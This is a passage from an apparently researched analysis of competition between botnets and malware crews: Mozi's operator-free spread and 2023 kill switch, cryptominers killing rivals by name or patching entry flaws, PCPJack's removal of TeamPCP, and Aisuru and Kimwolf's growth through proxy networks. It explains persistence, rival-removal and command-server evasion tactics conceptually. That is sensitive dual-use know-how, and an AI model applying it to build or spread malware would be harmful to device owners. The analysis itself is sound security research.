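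BrickerBot is unlikely to have caused Mirai's early decline in Latin America. According to its author's timeline, its large campaign there began in August 2017, months after Mirai had lost most of its Colombian devices. F5, another security company, saw a lull in attacks on connected devices in 2017 and had speculated that BrickerBot or Hajime might be responsible, but said it lacked the data to confirm the author's claims. F5 also called the claimed ten million devices "barely a blip" beside the 8.4 billion connected devices then expected to be in use. That comparison is wrong because most of those devices were never open to Mirai. Ten million is more than sixteen times Mirai's peak, so BrickerBot could have had a very large effect if the claim were true.

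The best argument for BrickerBot is that broken devices forced people to act. Owners have little reason to update a camera when they can't see that it is infected, and BrickerBot's author claimed that a "huge number" of cameras and recorders received updates after the autumn attacks. An outage could also lead a provider to block remote logins, which would protect the devices that still worked. But owners paid for the damage, some lost their internet connection for days, and F5 pointed out that they might buy replacements that were just as insecure.

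Hajime did much less harm to owners, but its author could have turned it into an attack botnet within about a day through an ordinary update. Wifatch's author admitted to a similar risk, that someone could steal the key that controlled the infected devices.

None of the three programs could protect devices against flaws their creators didn't know about. In late 2017, after BrickerBot had supposedly disabled most of the vulnerable devices, a Mirai variant called Satori grew quickly by using one new flaw. In a retirement statement, BrickerBot's author cited Satori's growth as a sign that the work had only delayed the problem.

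## Mozi, a botnet that kept spreading without its operators

Mozi, a botnet made up mostly of home routers and video recorders, appeared in September 2019. Chinese authorities arrested its authors in June 2021, and in 2023 someone sent the bots a command that disabled them, but thousands of devices were still spreading Mozi in 2025. Mozi is therefore a better test than Mirai of whether a botnet can keep spreading with nobody running it, and a rare chance to see how competing versions fare once nobody writes new ones.

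### How Mozi differs from Mirai

A Mozi bot finds and infects new devices itself, whereas Mirai's bots rely on the operator's loader to infect the devices they find. 360 Netlab, the research team of the Chinese security company Qihoo 360, described the process in *Mozi, Another Botnet Using DHT* in December 2019. Each bot runs a small web server that hosts a copy of Mozi, and a device that the bot breaks into normally downloads its copy from that server.

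This leaves defenders with no loader to shut down. *MoZombie* (Mohammed, Smaragdakis and Griffioen, 2026) counted 165,989 addresses that served copies of Mozi in 2025, compared with seven for an ordinary botnet.

Orders also pass from bot to bot. Like Hajime's bots, Mozi's find one another through BitTorrent's public network. When one bot requests addresses from another, it receives the current orders instead about a third of the time. Bots reject any order without a valid digital signature, so only someone with the authors' private key can command them.

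Mozi also survives a restart on most devices because it copies itself into the folders of programs that start automatically. It blocks remote logins, and can presumably restore that block after a restart before a rival gets in. Böck and colleagues found indirect evidence of this in Shodan, a service that scans the internet and records which devices answer. Shodan had information on 51% of the Hajime addresses they looked up but only 14% of the Mozi addresses. They suspected that Mozi came back too quickly after a restart for Shodan to find the device open.

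A Mozi bot takes a new identifier when it restarts, so published "lifetimes" of Mozi bots mostly measure the time between restarts. The infections can last much longer.

### Mixed ancestry

Sources disagree on whether Mozi descends from Mirai, Gafgyt (also called Bashlite) or both. In its first analysis, 360 Netlab found that Mozi reused Gafgyt code, including the attack routines, and that most antivirus programs had identified the first sample as Gafgyt. Böck and colleagues call Mozi a descendant of Mirai and say that its password guessing builds on Mirai's code. CenturyLink's *New Mozi malware family quietly amasses IoT bots* traces it to Gafgyt, Mirai and IoT Reaper.

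Part of the disagreement about Mozi's ancestry comes from looking at different versions. According to 360 Netlab's *The Mostly Dead Mozi and Its’ Lingering Bots* (August 2021), a version from January 2020 replaced Gafgyt's attack code with Mirai's. Mozi's developers took parts from several programs and wrote the peer-to-peer network themselves, so a family tree with one parent for each program doesn't fit this history.

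### Growth in 2019 and 2020

Mozi produced nearly 90% of the traffic from connected devices that IBM observed between October 2019 and June 2020. Total botnet activity rose enormously in the same months, so McMillen, Gao and DeBeck concluded in *A new botnet attack just mozied into town* that Mozi had added traffic to the total without removing its competitors.

That inference is reasonable, but a botnet's share of traffic can differ greatly from its share of infected hosts. In 2025 Mozi accounted for 81% of the addresses that sent exploits to Mohammed and colleagues' network telescope but only 3% of the packets. IBM's 90% could therefore correspond to a larger or much smaller share of infected devices.

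### Why Mozi and Hajime rarely met

Böck and colleagues began an eight-month crawl of Hajime and Mozi in July 2022, a year after the arrests. The two botnets were of similar size, but only 0.8% of their addresses overlapped. Most of that overlap probably came from separate devices sharing an address. To find takeovers, they looked for addresses where one botnet replaced the other within six hours and the two never appeared together. They found 611 in eight months.

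Hajime's bots used about 2.1 million different keys in those months, roughly one for each infection or reinfection. Mozi therefore had many opportunities to infect devices that Hajime had been using, but very few of these opportunities seem to have led to a Mozi infection.

Böck and colleagues concluded that the botnets did not compete for hosts, but their test could have missed some takeovers. It would not have detected one if the router got a new address when it restarted. The six-hour window was also short, since a different Mirai variant took more than 33 hours on average to reinfect a device in 2018.

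Hajime and Mozi mostly use different methods to break into devices. Hajime had ten and Mozi fifteen, with four in common. The shared methods were guessing remote login passwords, exploiting a flaw in Eir routers, and exploiting two flaws in the same type of fibre-optic router. About half of the Hajime addresses that Shodan had data on matched devices for which only Hajime had an exploit, mostly MikroTik routers.

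Böck and colleagues speculate that operators avoid one another's exploits to have devices to themselves, but more likely each author took whatever working exploits were available at the time. Hajime's author can't have been avoiding Mozi, because Hajime's last update came in 2018, before Mozi existed. Mozi's authors could have been avoiding Hajime, but then it is odd that they included the fibre-optic router flaws, which Hajime had been using for more than a year. The flaws they chose were also public, so any other botnet could use them.

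Earlier competition may also have contributed to the separation. If Hajime doesn't survive restarts, as Böck and colleagues say, Mozi would eventually take and keep any device that both programs could enter. By 2022 Mozi had had almost three years to take such devices, and Hajime might have had few left to lose. A low rate of takeovers in 2022 would be expected whether or not this displacement had happened. Counts of Hajime from 2019 to 2021 could help distinguish these possibilities if they show whether it shrank fastest in the networks where Mozi was growing.

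### The kill switch of August 2023

When 360 Netlab reported the arrests, it expected Mozi to shrink gradually but perhaps survive for a long time. A year later, Mozi was barely shrinking. Böck and colleagues measured an average loss of 1.3 bots a day, or about 300 out of 17,000 over eight months.

Mozi's activity collapsed in India on 8 August 2023 and in China on 16 August. Using Shadowserver's data, The Hacker News (2023) reported a fall from about 13,300 hosts on 7 August to 3,500 on 10 August. These figures predate the drop in China, so they cover only the first part of the collapse.

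The antivirus company ESET found the probable cause on 27 September. ESET's *Who killed Mozi?* describes an order, sent eight times, for bots to install an update. The update stopped Mozi, replaced its file, turned off remote logins and blocked several ports. It carried a valid signature, so ESET suspected either Mozi's authors or Chinese police who had made them cooperate. The same update plausibly caused the August collapse, but this is an inference, because ESET lists the server hosting the update as first seen on 20 September, more than a month after the drop in India.

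ESET's Ivan Bešina told Dark Reading (*Somebody Just Killed the Mozi Botnet*) that the update was a stripped-down Mozi with no networking. It restarted with the device and kept the ports closed. Like Welchia's patch, it removed a program and locked the host in a way that survived a restart, but it couldn't spread as Welchia did, so it protected only the devices that received it.

The bots don't seem to have kept passing the order on. Mohammed and colleagues found five sets of orders circulating among them in 2025, and none contained an instruction to install an update. A device infected after the kill switch was sent would therefore have had little chance of receiving it from another bot.

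### Mozi in 2025

Mohammed and colleagues found an average of 12,501 infected hosts a day. Every five minutes, they asked bots for their lists of other bots. They also ran a network telescope that accepted connections so that it could record exploits. Some addresses on the bots' lists could have belonged to researchers posing as bots. Of the 172,706 listed addresses that sent this telescope no exploits, all but 6,065 sent packets to a larger, passive telescope, so most of them were evidently still looking for new hosts.

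The median lifetime of an identifier was 10.4 hours and the mean was 48.8 hours, so a minority of bots ran for a very long time. Some of the longest lifetimes may combine several devices, since Mozi's identifiers are not always unique.

The long-running bots matter because each bot keeps a list of 128 others and doesn't drop those that still respond, so a bot that stays online appears on more and more lists. Mohammed and colleagues identified 710 nodes that appeared more than 5,000 times in the lists they collected, and 97% of all nodes had listed at least one of them. Of the 710, 83 were active throughout the measurements, and 71% of nodes had listed at least one of those 83.

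Mohammed and colleagues describe these nodes as the network's backbone and suggest that removing them could disrupt it. But they could not identify the devices, and some may not be infected. 360 Netlab's *P2P Botnets* explains how researchers track botnets by running fake nodes, which sometimes send regular messages to stay on the bots' lists. Such a node would be permanently online and widely listed, like the 83. Mohammed and colleagues' check on scanning doesn't rule this out, because the 83 nodes could easily be among the 6,065 addresses that never scanned.

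Even if all 710 are real bots, Mozi probably doesn't need them to spread. A bot finds devices by scanning and gives them its own copy of the program, and it uses its list of other bots only to pass on orders. Investigators used false list entries to cut off Sality, a peer-to-peer botnet that had run for 23 years. Martin (2026), in *Sality, one of the longest-running botnets, finally gets disrupted*, reports that more than 15,000 machines still needed cleaning. The same method would stop Mozi's bots from getting orders, but they would keep scanning for new devices.

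### Comparing the counts

Mohammed and colleagues' 2025 daily average is 40% lower than the comparable figure from Böck and colleagues, who counted 20,672 addresses in a day. Mohammed and colleagues describe their average as in line with earlier studies, but the figure they cite from Böck and colleagues, about 17,000, was measured differently. It is the sum of the largest number of bots active at once in each network, which came to 17,125.

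Mozi may not have shrunk by that much, because the later study probably missed more bots. Mohammed and colleagues ran their crawler from a single address to avoid filling the bots' lists with their own entries, although this made it slower to find bots. Böck and colleagues' count had risen when they added a crawler in another location. Trackers also disagreed about autumn 2022, when 360 Netlab ranked Hajime above Mozi but Böck and colleagues counted more Mozi bots than Hajime bots.

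It's also unclear how far Mozi recovered from the kill switch. The last figure, 12,501, comes from a different method than the earlier 13,300 and 3,500, so the three together aren't good evidence of an almost complete recovery. Shadowserver's own counts from 2023 to 2025 would be a better guide.

The set of infected devices certainly changed over time. In 2022 and 2023, China, Russia, India and Greece had 93% of Mozi's infections, and Pakistan had fewer than 70 at a time. By 2025 a single Pakistani network had about 2,000 infected addresses, and Greece was no longer among the ten countries with the most infections. One Russian provider, which once had 4,671 bots, lost nearly all of them in December 2022. The total can therefore stay fairly steady while infections fall sharply in some places and grow in others.

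### Five versions and no new ones

Over seven months, Mohammed and colleagues collected 413 copies of Mozi and managed to unpack 347. They sorted these by the text inside them, such as the passwords Mozi tries, and found five versions, all still spreading. No new version appeared, and the number of addresses spreading each version stayed roughly stable, except that the number spreading version 1 began to rise around August 2025.

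With no new versions, selection could only change the proportions of the existing five, and for most of the period it barely changed them. If the ratio between two versions had doubled over the seven months, the selection coefficient would have been 0.0033 a day. MASUTA grew at more than 400 times that rate in Vietnam in 2018.

The five versions may have been about equally good at spreading, especially if worse ones had already died out. Locking and persistence would also slow any change, because a version that keeps its hosts through restarts leaves few devices for the others to infect. Or they may not have been competing for the same devices. 360 Netlab found separate Mozi programs for different types of processor, and if the five versions partly reflect that division, each would have had hosts that the others couldn't use.

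In early September 2025, infections in Pakistan increased sharply. At one provider, Cyber Internet Services, the number of infected addresses rose from 4 to 1,014. Most of the new attacks from the affected networks used an old flaw in Netgear routers, and version 1 became much more common on those networks. Mohammed and colleagues suspect that old, insecure devices had been added to them, so version 1's rise probably had little to do with any advantage of its own.

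Each Mozi bot passes on its own version, so the first version to reach a group of open devices can end up on nearly all of them. Biologists call this a founder effect. If version 1 arrived first, it would gain share, and the formula would give a positive selection coefficient, even if all five versions spread equally well. Mohammed and colleagues say elsewhere that they could not link version 1's rise to any event and that it may be random. The rise began a few weeks before the jump in Pakistan, so the founder effect may explain only part of it. If version 1 also gained on the others in networks that had been infected for years, it probably had an advantage.

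Mozi copies itself almost perfectly, so it can't acquire an exploit for a new router without a programmer, whereas bacteria left alone for several years would produce new mutants. Mozi depends on devices with old flaws, and there are still many of them. Censys found about 117,000 exposed login pages for one type of fibre-optic router in 2026, though some of those routers may not be vulnerable to Mozi.

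It's less certain that nobody has changed Mozi since the arrests. The exploit Mohammed and colleagues recorded most often targets a flaw that the public catalogue lists under 2022, a year after the arrests. They cite the exploit as evidence that Mozi is out of date, but it could also mean that someone updated Mozi after June 2021. The 2022 listing doesn't prove there was an update, because flaws sometimes enter the catalogue years after attackers start using them.

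*Mozi Resurfaces as Androxgh0st Botnet* (CloudSEK, November 2024) reports that another botnet, Androxgh0st, was installing Mozi on devices, based on logs from Androxgh0st's command servers. If so, some Mozi infections may have had an operator's help. Mozi had no new versions or commands in 2025, but an operator could still have installed old copies.

### What kept Mozi going

Griffioen and Doerr had concluded that the Mirai botnets of 2018 would die out without their operators, although their estimate of R0 was weak evidence for this. Mozi's survival doesn't contradict their conclusion, because a Mirai botnet needs a loader to spread and Mozi doesn't. Without its loader, a Mirai botnet has an R0 of zero, however fast its bots scan.

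Persistence also raises R0 by making infections last longer. Suppose a device restarts every twelve hours and its owner replaces it after thirty days. A Mirai infection would last half a day at most, and a Mozi infection could last sixty times as long. Mozi could then infect new hosts at a sixtieth of Mirai's rate and still have the same R0. Mozi's fifteen ways of breaking into devices also raise its R0 by giving it more devices to infect.

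Hajime's survival suggests that delivery from bot to bot matters more than surviving restarts. It still had about 14,000 bots in 2022 and 2023, four years after its last update, although it apparently had to reinfect a device after every restart. The comparison is imperfect because Hajime's author, who was never publicly identified, may have continued to help it spread. But Blaster, which also needed no operator, was still infecting new computers a year after its release.

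The Record's *Mozi botnet authors arrested in China* says that most botnets of connected devices can now outlive their operators. It gives the example of Hoaxcalls, whose bots stayed active after a takedown in April 2020. But peer-to-peer botnets like Mozi remained rare. Trend Micro's *Uncleanable and Unkillable* found only five such families and judged that Mirai clones dominated, though it had no reliable infection counts.

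One reason may be that people choose which designs to copy, and a botnet that keeps running after its operator's arrest is no longer useful to them. Mirai's code was also free and ready to use. Passing orders between bots is also slow. In January 2020 Mozi's authors added a way for bots to take attack orders from an ordinary command server, which made attacks faster and, according to 360 Netlab, would have let them rent the botnet to others.

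## Cryptocurrency miners fighting over cloud servers

Unlike botnets that sell attacks, botnets that mine cryptocurrency don't need customers. The infected machines do calculations for a digital currency, often Monero. A mining pool, which combines the work of many computers, pays the operator according to how much work the machines do. Cameras and routers are too slow to earn much this way, so mining crews mostly look for servers, including those that companies rent from cloud providers such as Amazon and Google.

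### What a rival costs

A miner normally uses all the processor time it can get. If a second miner on the same server tries to use as much, each gets about half, and the first operator's income from that server halves while both run. By contrast, two attack bots on one camera interfere little with each other between attacks.

The income per server can be tiny. *React2Shell in the Wild*, by the security company ELLIO, reports that one crew's mining-pool account in December 2025 had 222 machines with an expected income of €2.63 a day, or about 1.2 cents each. A crew that earns so little per server needs many servers, and removing rivals is an easy way to earn more from the ones it already has. Evicting an equal rival from two shared servers brings in as much as infecting one new server that nobody else is using.

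A rival's miner can also make an operator lose the whole server. Owners easily notice a processor running at full capacity, and an owner who investigates may remove every infection. Intruders who don't mine face the same risk, and some of them remove miners too.

### Lists of programs to stop

Mining malware often contains a list of file or process names used by rivals, and stops any that it finds. Security Affairs' *Pacha Group declares war to rival crypto mining hacking groups* dates the Rocke crew's use of this practice to April 2018. A second crew, Pacha, appeared that September. Intezer's *Technical Analysis* of Pacha's early malware found a general list of miners, including Korkerds, DDG and XMRig, a free mining program that many crews use.

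Pacha was concentrating on Rocke by May 2019, when CERT-EU (2019), the cybersecurity service of the European Union's institutions, wrote a memo about the two crews. Intezer's *War on the Cloud* describes new versions of Pacha's malware largely aimed at disabling Rocke's miners, and Intezer recognised several of Rocke's file names in the updated list. Pacha had also added a list of internet addresses, and Security Affairs explains that the malware sent any traffic for those addresses back to the infected server. A Rocke miner whose name wasn't on the first list could keep running, but it couldn't reach the machines it needed to connect to. Pacha's author had clearly studied Rocke's programs, but as with NetSky, the code doesn't show how many machines one crew took from the other.

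TeamTNT, another mining crew, had a similar feud with a crew called Kinsing. Trend Micro lists "Competitor Killer" and "Kinsing Killer" among TeamTNT's campaigns. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, reported that TeamTNT also copied Kinsing's routine for removing Alibaba's security software from servers. Unit 42 also found scripts that it attributes to a third crew, WatchDog, in TeamTNT's malware collections, and suspected WatchDog of posing as TeamTNT. Because of this borrowing, code found on a server may identify the crew that first wrote it rather than the one that installed it.

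A miner's simplest defence against rivals that remove programs by name is to change its own name. In October 2020 TeamTNT released a miner called Black-T that began by clearing rivals off the server. TechNadu reports that its list of targets included kswapd0, ntpd and auditd, which are also the names of ordinary Linux programs that manage memory, set the clock and keep security logs. Rivals had evidently disguised their miners as these programs. A removal routine that checks only names can't distinguish the disguised miner from the real program, and may stop something the server needs. Intezer's *TeamTNT Cryptomining Explosion* describes how TeamTNT went further and hid its own programs from the system's list of running processes, where a rival's removal routine would normally look.

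Lists of rivals' names probably favour new miners over common ones. A crew can list only the rivals it knows about, so common miners appear on many lists while a new one appears on none. Biologists call this negative frequency-dependent selection, in which a variant loses its advantage as it becomes common. A miner's selection coefficient would fall as its share rose, even with plenty of servers left to infect. Nobody seems to have measured this effect for miners.

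Some crews check for rivals continually, not just when they first enter a server. Elastic describes a miner that goes through its list of rivals every two seconds, so a listed rival can still enter the server but can't run for long. In December 2025 CloudSEK found malware that stopped any running program not on a list of allowed ones, about every 45 seconds. Using a new name doesn't protect a rival from this method, but the method could also stop part of the owner's website if that part was not on the list.

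### Closing the flaw after entry

Other intruders keep rivals out by blocking the flaw they used to get in. In January 2020, several groups attacked NetScaler, a Citrix device that companies use to manage traffic to their applications. Ballenthin and Madeley (2020), in *Vigilante Deploying Mitigation for Citrix NetScaler Vulnerability While Maintaining Backdoor*, described an intruder who removed miners from these devices and installed a program that their company, FireEye, named NOTROBIN.

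Attackers using this flaw first wrote a file to the device and then sent a second request to run it. NOTROBIN searched the relevant folder eight times a second and deleted suspicious files, usually before the second request arrived. It did not delete files marked with a secret key, so its operator could still get in through the same flaw. FireEye recovered nearly 100 keys and had not seen the same copy of NOTROBIN at more than one client. A rival who learned one key would therefore have gained access to few other devices.

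Ballenthin and Madeley also checked how well this worked on one device. Several attackers had broken into it before NOTROBIN arrived on 12 January, and more than a dozen attempts failed over the next three days. Few reports compare break-ins on the same machine before and after it was locked, though one device is a very small sample.

The second case involves ActiveMQ, software that passes messages between programs. *Patching for persistence*, a 2025 report by Johns, Brook and Edmonds for the security company Red Canary, describes an intruder who probed dozens of vulnerable cloud servers and continued with a handful. After setting up other ways to return, the intruder downloaded the official fix from its public source and replaced the vulnerable files. Other attackers had used the same flaw to install ransomware and Kinsing's miners, but they could no longer use it to enter a server fixed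 this way.

Johns and colleagues think the intruder was mainly trying to avoid detection. A scan for known flaws would find nothing wrong with the server, and clumsier attackers could not alert the owner by exploiting the flaw. Keeping other attackers off the server was a further benefit. The Citrix intruder may have removed miners for similar reasons, since their heavy processor use would have drawn attention.

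Welchia had also installed an official patch, in 2003, but it was programmed to delete itself afterwards. The ActiveMQ intruder stayed, which left the server's owner worse off in one respect, because with the flaw gone the compromised machine looked safe. Both kinds of patching have the same effect on a rival trying to get in. The ActiveMQ fix would remain after the intruder had gone, unlike NOTROBIN's protection, which lasted only while NOTROBIN was running.

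Neither report describes a program that spread by itself. These were contests between operators, who chose the servers and installed the tools on them.

### The rush on React2Shell

On 3 December 2025 a flaw called React2Shell became public. It affected React, a popular tool for building websites, and let anyone run programs on a vulnerable server by sending it a single web request. Microsoft (2025) detected attacks from 5 December and found that most of the malicious programs delivered were miners. Bitsight's *CVE-2025-55182* reports more than 68,000 related requests to the company's honeypots in the first days, from 65 addresses, and identifies three mining botnets.

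The Japanese computer emergency response centre JPCERT/CC reconstructed what happened to one server. The times in this table, from JPCERT/CC's *Multiple Threat Actors Rapidly Exploit React2Shell* (2026), run from the first recorded infection, on the afternoon of 5 December:

| Hours after first infection | Event |
|---:|---|
| 0 | Miner installed |
| 16 | Miner installed |
| 18 to 19 | Backdoor installed in three steps or attempts |
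| 23 | Remote access tool set to run every hour |
| 28 | Two more programs for remote control installed |
| 45 | Miner installed |
| 49 | Unidentified program set to run every minute |
| 52 | Website replaced with a warning to fix the flaw |

More than 100 addresses sent the server suspicious requests over those three days. None of the early intruders seems to have closed the flaw, since others kept arriving for two days. Closing it may not have been worth the trouble. The ActiveMQ intruder only had to swap two files, but fixing React generally means updating and rebuilding the website, which could break it and alert the owner.

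The three miner installations may not be the work of three crews. The second installation script had the same name as the first with ".1" added, which a common download tool adds when a file of that name already exists. The same crew had probably returned while its earlier script was still on the server. One copy of the miner is identical, once unpacked, to a file ELLIO collected from a crew it calls "nuts". But both are copies of XMRig, and two crews could easily have downloaded the same public release. The account that receives the money would be better evidence of who was mining.

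About 65% of the malicious payloads recorded by ELLIO's sensors came from nuts and about 35% from a second campaign, "rondo". These are shares of attempted attacks, not of infected servers. Nuts installed a Mirai variant and a renamed copy of the XMRig miner. Every 45 seconds it stopped a list of programs, including any called "xmrig" or "rondo". Renaming the miner therefore protected it from nuts' own removal routine as well as from those of rivals.

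ELLIO wondered whether the inclusion of "rondo" was a sign of a turf war. CloudSEK later attributed the nuts files to the operators of RondoDox, the botnet behind the rondo campaign, and described one of them as a loader for it. If CloudSEK is right, the routine may have been removing older copies of the operators' own malware as part of an update, so a name on a removal list doesn't prove that the malware belongs to a rival. ELLIO's interpretation seems more likely for early December, because the two campaigns then used different servers and nuts stopped rondo repeatedly, not just once during installation. The operators could also have started working together or taken over one another's tools later that month.

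OffSeq's *More React2Shell Exploits CVE-2025-55182* (2025) includes a guess from 15 December that servers open to the simplest attacks had already been exploited several times. The Japanese server fits that description, but without similar histories for many servers, nobody can say how often a new miner removed an old one rather than running beside it. New crews could also join with little effort. SC Media's *AI-generated React2Shell malware infects 90-plus hosts* reports that in February 2026 the security company Darktrace found a mining campaign whose code an AI model had apparently written.

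### PCPJack's removal of TeamPCP

PCPJack is a worm that steals passwords and access keys from cloud servers. The security company SentinelOne found it on 28 April 2026. According to SentinelOne's *PCPJack* (2026), one of the first things the worm does on a new server is remove the tools of a single rival group, TeamPCP. TeamPCP had attacked many of the same kinds of cloud services in December 2025, and became widely known in early 2026 after compromising Trivy, a program developers use to find security flaws.

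PCPJack spreads by exploiting React2Shell and several other flaws, by entering cloud services left open without a password, and by using login keys stolen from infected machines. TeamPCP could not have kept it out by closing just one flaw. SentinelOne suspected that a former TeamPCP member wrote the worm, because it attacked similar services and detected the group's tools, but SentinelOne had no firm evidence of a connection.

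PCPJack doesn't mine cryptocurrency, so it wasn't competing for processor time. Some of TeamPCP's campaigns did include miners, which could have alerted the server's owner. If both groups stole from the same server, they would also be selling the same passwords. Removing TeamPCP's malware only partly prevents this, because TeamPCP keeps whatever it has already stolen.

The removal routine looks for names associated with TeamPCP, so it can miss new tools. TeamPCP could change its tools quickly. Unit 42 found that during the Trivy attack, TeamPCP replaced one script with a redesigned version two hours after releasing the original.

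Each server infected by PCPJack sends the worm's operator a report with a field called "PCP replaced", which records whether the worm has removed TeamPCP from the server. A collection of these reports would show what fraction of PCPJack's new hosts were taken from TeamPCP, but SentinelOne published no totals. Such direct evidence of displacement is missing for the earlier mining feuds.

The other available number does not fill this gap. It is a count of 230 installations, in one run, of a tool that turned infected servers into email relays. The count comes from files that an operator had left on an open server, which the security company Hunt.io found in March 2026 and described in *PCPJack Hijacked 230 AWS, GCP, and Azure Servers* (2026). Hunt.io linked the tool to PCPJack with moderate confidence, mainly because both used the same command server.

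The 230 installations of the relay tool do not amount to 230 evictions of TeamPCP. The tool was installed through Sliver, a remote control program that SentinelOne found in a second set of PCPJack tools. Hunt.io says the script that installs Sliver also removes TeamPCP's files, but SentinelOne's more detailed analysis places the removal routine in the script that installs the worm instead. There may also be fewer than 230 servers, because the files list copies of Sliver and Hunt.io found signs of two copies on one machine.

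## RapperBot, Aisuru, Kimwolf and the devices freed by takedowns, 2025 to 2026

In August 2025, American investigators took control of RapperBot, a botnet of mostly video recorders that its operators used to sell attacks. Aisuru, a rival descended from Mirai, soon infected many of the same devices. In March 2026, the authorities targeted the command servers of Aisuru and three related botnets, and more than twenty smaller botnets soon competed for the same kind of device. Like Code Red II's end date in 2001, each takedown removed a large competitor almost overnight.

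### RapperBot's devices

According to the U.S. Department of Justice, investigators searched the Oregon home of RapperBot's alleged operator, Ethan Foltz, on 6 August 2025, stopped the botnet's attacks and gained administrative control of it. McMillan (2025), in *The FBI Destroyed an Internet Weapon, but Criminals Picked Up the Pieces*, reported on 15 September that the takedown had freed as many as 95,000 devices and set off a race to infect them. Damian Menscher, a Google engineer, told the Wall Street Journal that Aisuru then took more than a quarter of the devices.

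Nobody seems to have published how many days this took, but it took at most 40, the time between the search and the article. Menscher said Aisuru had immediately used the devices in record-breaking attacks, and the network company Cloudflare measured a record attack on 1 September. If RapperBot's former devices took part in that attack, Aisuru had many of them within 26 days of the search.

Individual devices may have passed from one botnet to another much faster. Roland Dobbins of the security company Netscout told KrebsOnSecurity (2025) that a cleaned device generally picks up other malware within minutes of going back online. In 2018, a different Mirai variant took more than 33 hours on average to reinfect a device. Dobbins gave an engineer's impression rather than a measurement, but a large increase in the number of bots searching for devices would shorten the time to reinfection.

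McMillan doesn't explain how Menscher arrived at the share. Google protects websites from such attacks, so its engineers could have looked for addresses that took part first in RapperBot's attacks and later in Aisuru's. If they did, they would have missed devices whose providers had given them new addresses in between, and the true share would probably be higher.

The number of devices is also uncertain. Prosecutors estimated 65,000 to 95,000, according to CBS News, so most reports give only the top of the range. Jérôme Meyer, a researcher at Nokia Deepfield, Nokia's network analysis unit, puts RapperBot at 30,000 to 50,000 in the slides for his talk *The $30 Trojan horse* (Meyer, 2026). Nokia Deepfield describes RapperBot as a later stage of Eleven11bot, whose size researchers had already disputed in March 2025. A quarter of RapperBot could therefore be anywhere from about 8,000 to 24,000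 devices.

FastNetMon's *End may be near for Aisuru and Kimwolf botnets* (2026) summarises measurements by Black Lotus Labs, the research team of the network company Lumen. Aisuru's daily average rose from about 50,000 active bots to 200,000 within weeks of the takedown. Even 24,000 devices from RapperBot would account for only about a sixth of that increase, and all 95,000 would account for less than two thirds.

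Aisuru had other ways to grow. In April 2025, one of its operators reportedly broke into the update server of Totolink, a maker of cheap routers. Meyer attributes the infection of more than 100,000 routers to that break-in. XLab, a Chinese security company, reported in *The Most Powerful Ever?* that Aisuru stayed at around 300,000 devices after Totolink fixed the problem. By late October, KrebsOnSecurity (2025) put the total at 700,000 or more. These totals are hard to reconcile with Lumen's daily averages unless they include devices that Aisuru had infected and then lost.

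Aisuru gained hosts that RapperBot had held, but this was closer to recapture than to displacement because police had already disabled RapperBot. The takedown also stopped RapperBot's operator from reinfecting devices from a saved list, which is usually the previous holder's advantage.

Aisuru then seems to have kept many of its devices for days at a time. Cloudflare's *Aisuru botnet* reports that addresses seen in earlier attacks produced 43% of the traffic at first and nearly 87% ten days later. Cloudflare took this as a sign that the botnet was stabilising. Some of the rise occurs simply because the list of known addresses grows with every attack. But in the same period, from 3 October, Cloudflare saw a surge of new addresses, which should have lowered the percentage.

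### Kimwolf and the boxes behind home routers

The surge came as Aisuru's operators were starting a second botnet, Kimwolf. KrebsOnSecurity (2026) reports that they used Aisuru to seed it in October 2025, though other accounts say Kimwolf split from Aisuru in August. Kimwolf infected cheap, unofficial Android TV boxes, which most botnets couldn't reach because home routers normally block incoming connections.

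It reached them through residential proxy networks, whose operators rent out home internet connections so that a customer's traffic appears to come from a household. Some operators pay app developers to include their software, and some cheap TV boxes come with it installed. The box opens a connection from inside the home, which the router allows, and the customer's traffic comes in through that connection.

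Many proxy networks did not stop customers from sending requests to the box itself. The boxes also often had Android Debug Bridge, a developer maintenance tool, switched on with no password. Anyone who rented access to such a box could therefore use the tool to install a program. Kimwolf's operators did this on a huge scale, then rented out the infected boxes as proxies. According to The Hacker News (2026), they also leased infected boxes to search the surrounding home networks for more devices.

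Kimwolf's spread depended more on its operators than Mirai's did, because they could buy access to a proxy network and work through its boxes instead of relying on random scanning. Network telescopes, which had measured Mirai well, would have recorded little of Kimwolf's spread because the requests went to addresses inside home networks.

By mid-October, Lumen counted about 800,000 active Kimwolf bots, an increase of 300% within days. That implies Kimwolf started from about 200,000, the same as Lumen's figure for Aisuru in September. Some of the earliest Kimwolf bots may have been Aisuru's bots running a new program, since the malware on the operators' servers first connected to Aisuru's command servers and later to Kimwolf's.

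In late October a domain name used by Kimwolf briefly topped Cloudflare's ranking of the most requested names, ahead of Google. This is poor evidence of the botnet's size. KrebsOnSecurity reports that Cloudflare's chief executive accused the operators of using their bots to push up the ranking. Three later estimates are better. XLab took over one of the botnet's command domains on 30 November, and its *Kimwolf Exposed* gives 1.8 million infected devices. The security company Synthient estimated more than two million, and Nokia estimated about three million at the peak.

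Most of these devices were new hosts for attack botnets. In CyberScoop's *Kimwolf botnet’s swift rise to 2M infected devices agitates security researchers*, Lumen's Chris Formosa calls them an "untapped population" that no other botnet had been able to use. Kimwolf passed Aisuru in attack traffic in November 2025, and it could have done so without taking any devices from Aisuru. Three million boxes is several times the number of devices RapperBot and Aisuru had combined, by most estimates, so infecting previously unused devices gained far more hosts here than competing for RapperBot's.

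Many of the boxes already ran a proxy program, and some were probably also part of a network that Google said had used more than 10 million Android devices to click on advertisements. These earlier programs made Kimwolf's spread easier, much as Code Red II's backdoors had helped Nimda. The proxy companies had reason to object to the attacks, because a box that takes part in a conspicuous attack may be cleaned or disconnected, and customers paid up to $95 to rent one American home IP address for two weeks. Nokia's *One year later* (2026) describes months of puzzlement over why proxy companies would allow the attacks, but the discovery of the flaw suggested that they had not allowed them.

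A botnet rarely remains the only one using a particular method to infect devices. When KrebsOnSecurity (2026) described Kimwolf's method on 2 January, Synthient already expected other criminals to take an interest in it.

### The loss of 550 command servers

Lumen began blocking the command servers of Aisuru and Kimwolf in early October 2025. It discarded traffic to and from them, so bots communicating across its network could no longer receive commands. By mid-January it had blocked more than 550 servers. The botnets probably never had that many at once, because the operators kept setting up replacements, sometimes within hours. After one block in October, a Kimwolf domain name moved to another address at the same hosting company. Traffic to a server that distributed the malware then rose sharply, probably because the operators were sending their bots an update.

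The operators also changed Kimwolf so that its bots looked up the servers' addresses in records on the Ethereum blockchain, a public ledger copied across thousands of computers, where no hosting company or domain registrar can delete an entry. On 3 February 2026 Unit 42 found a seventh version with five routes to those records and a backup server on Tor, a network that hides where servers are. Unit 42 describes the backup as a direct response to servers being blocked in December.

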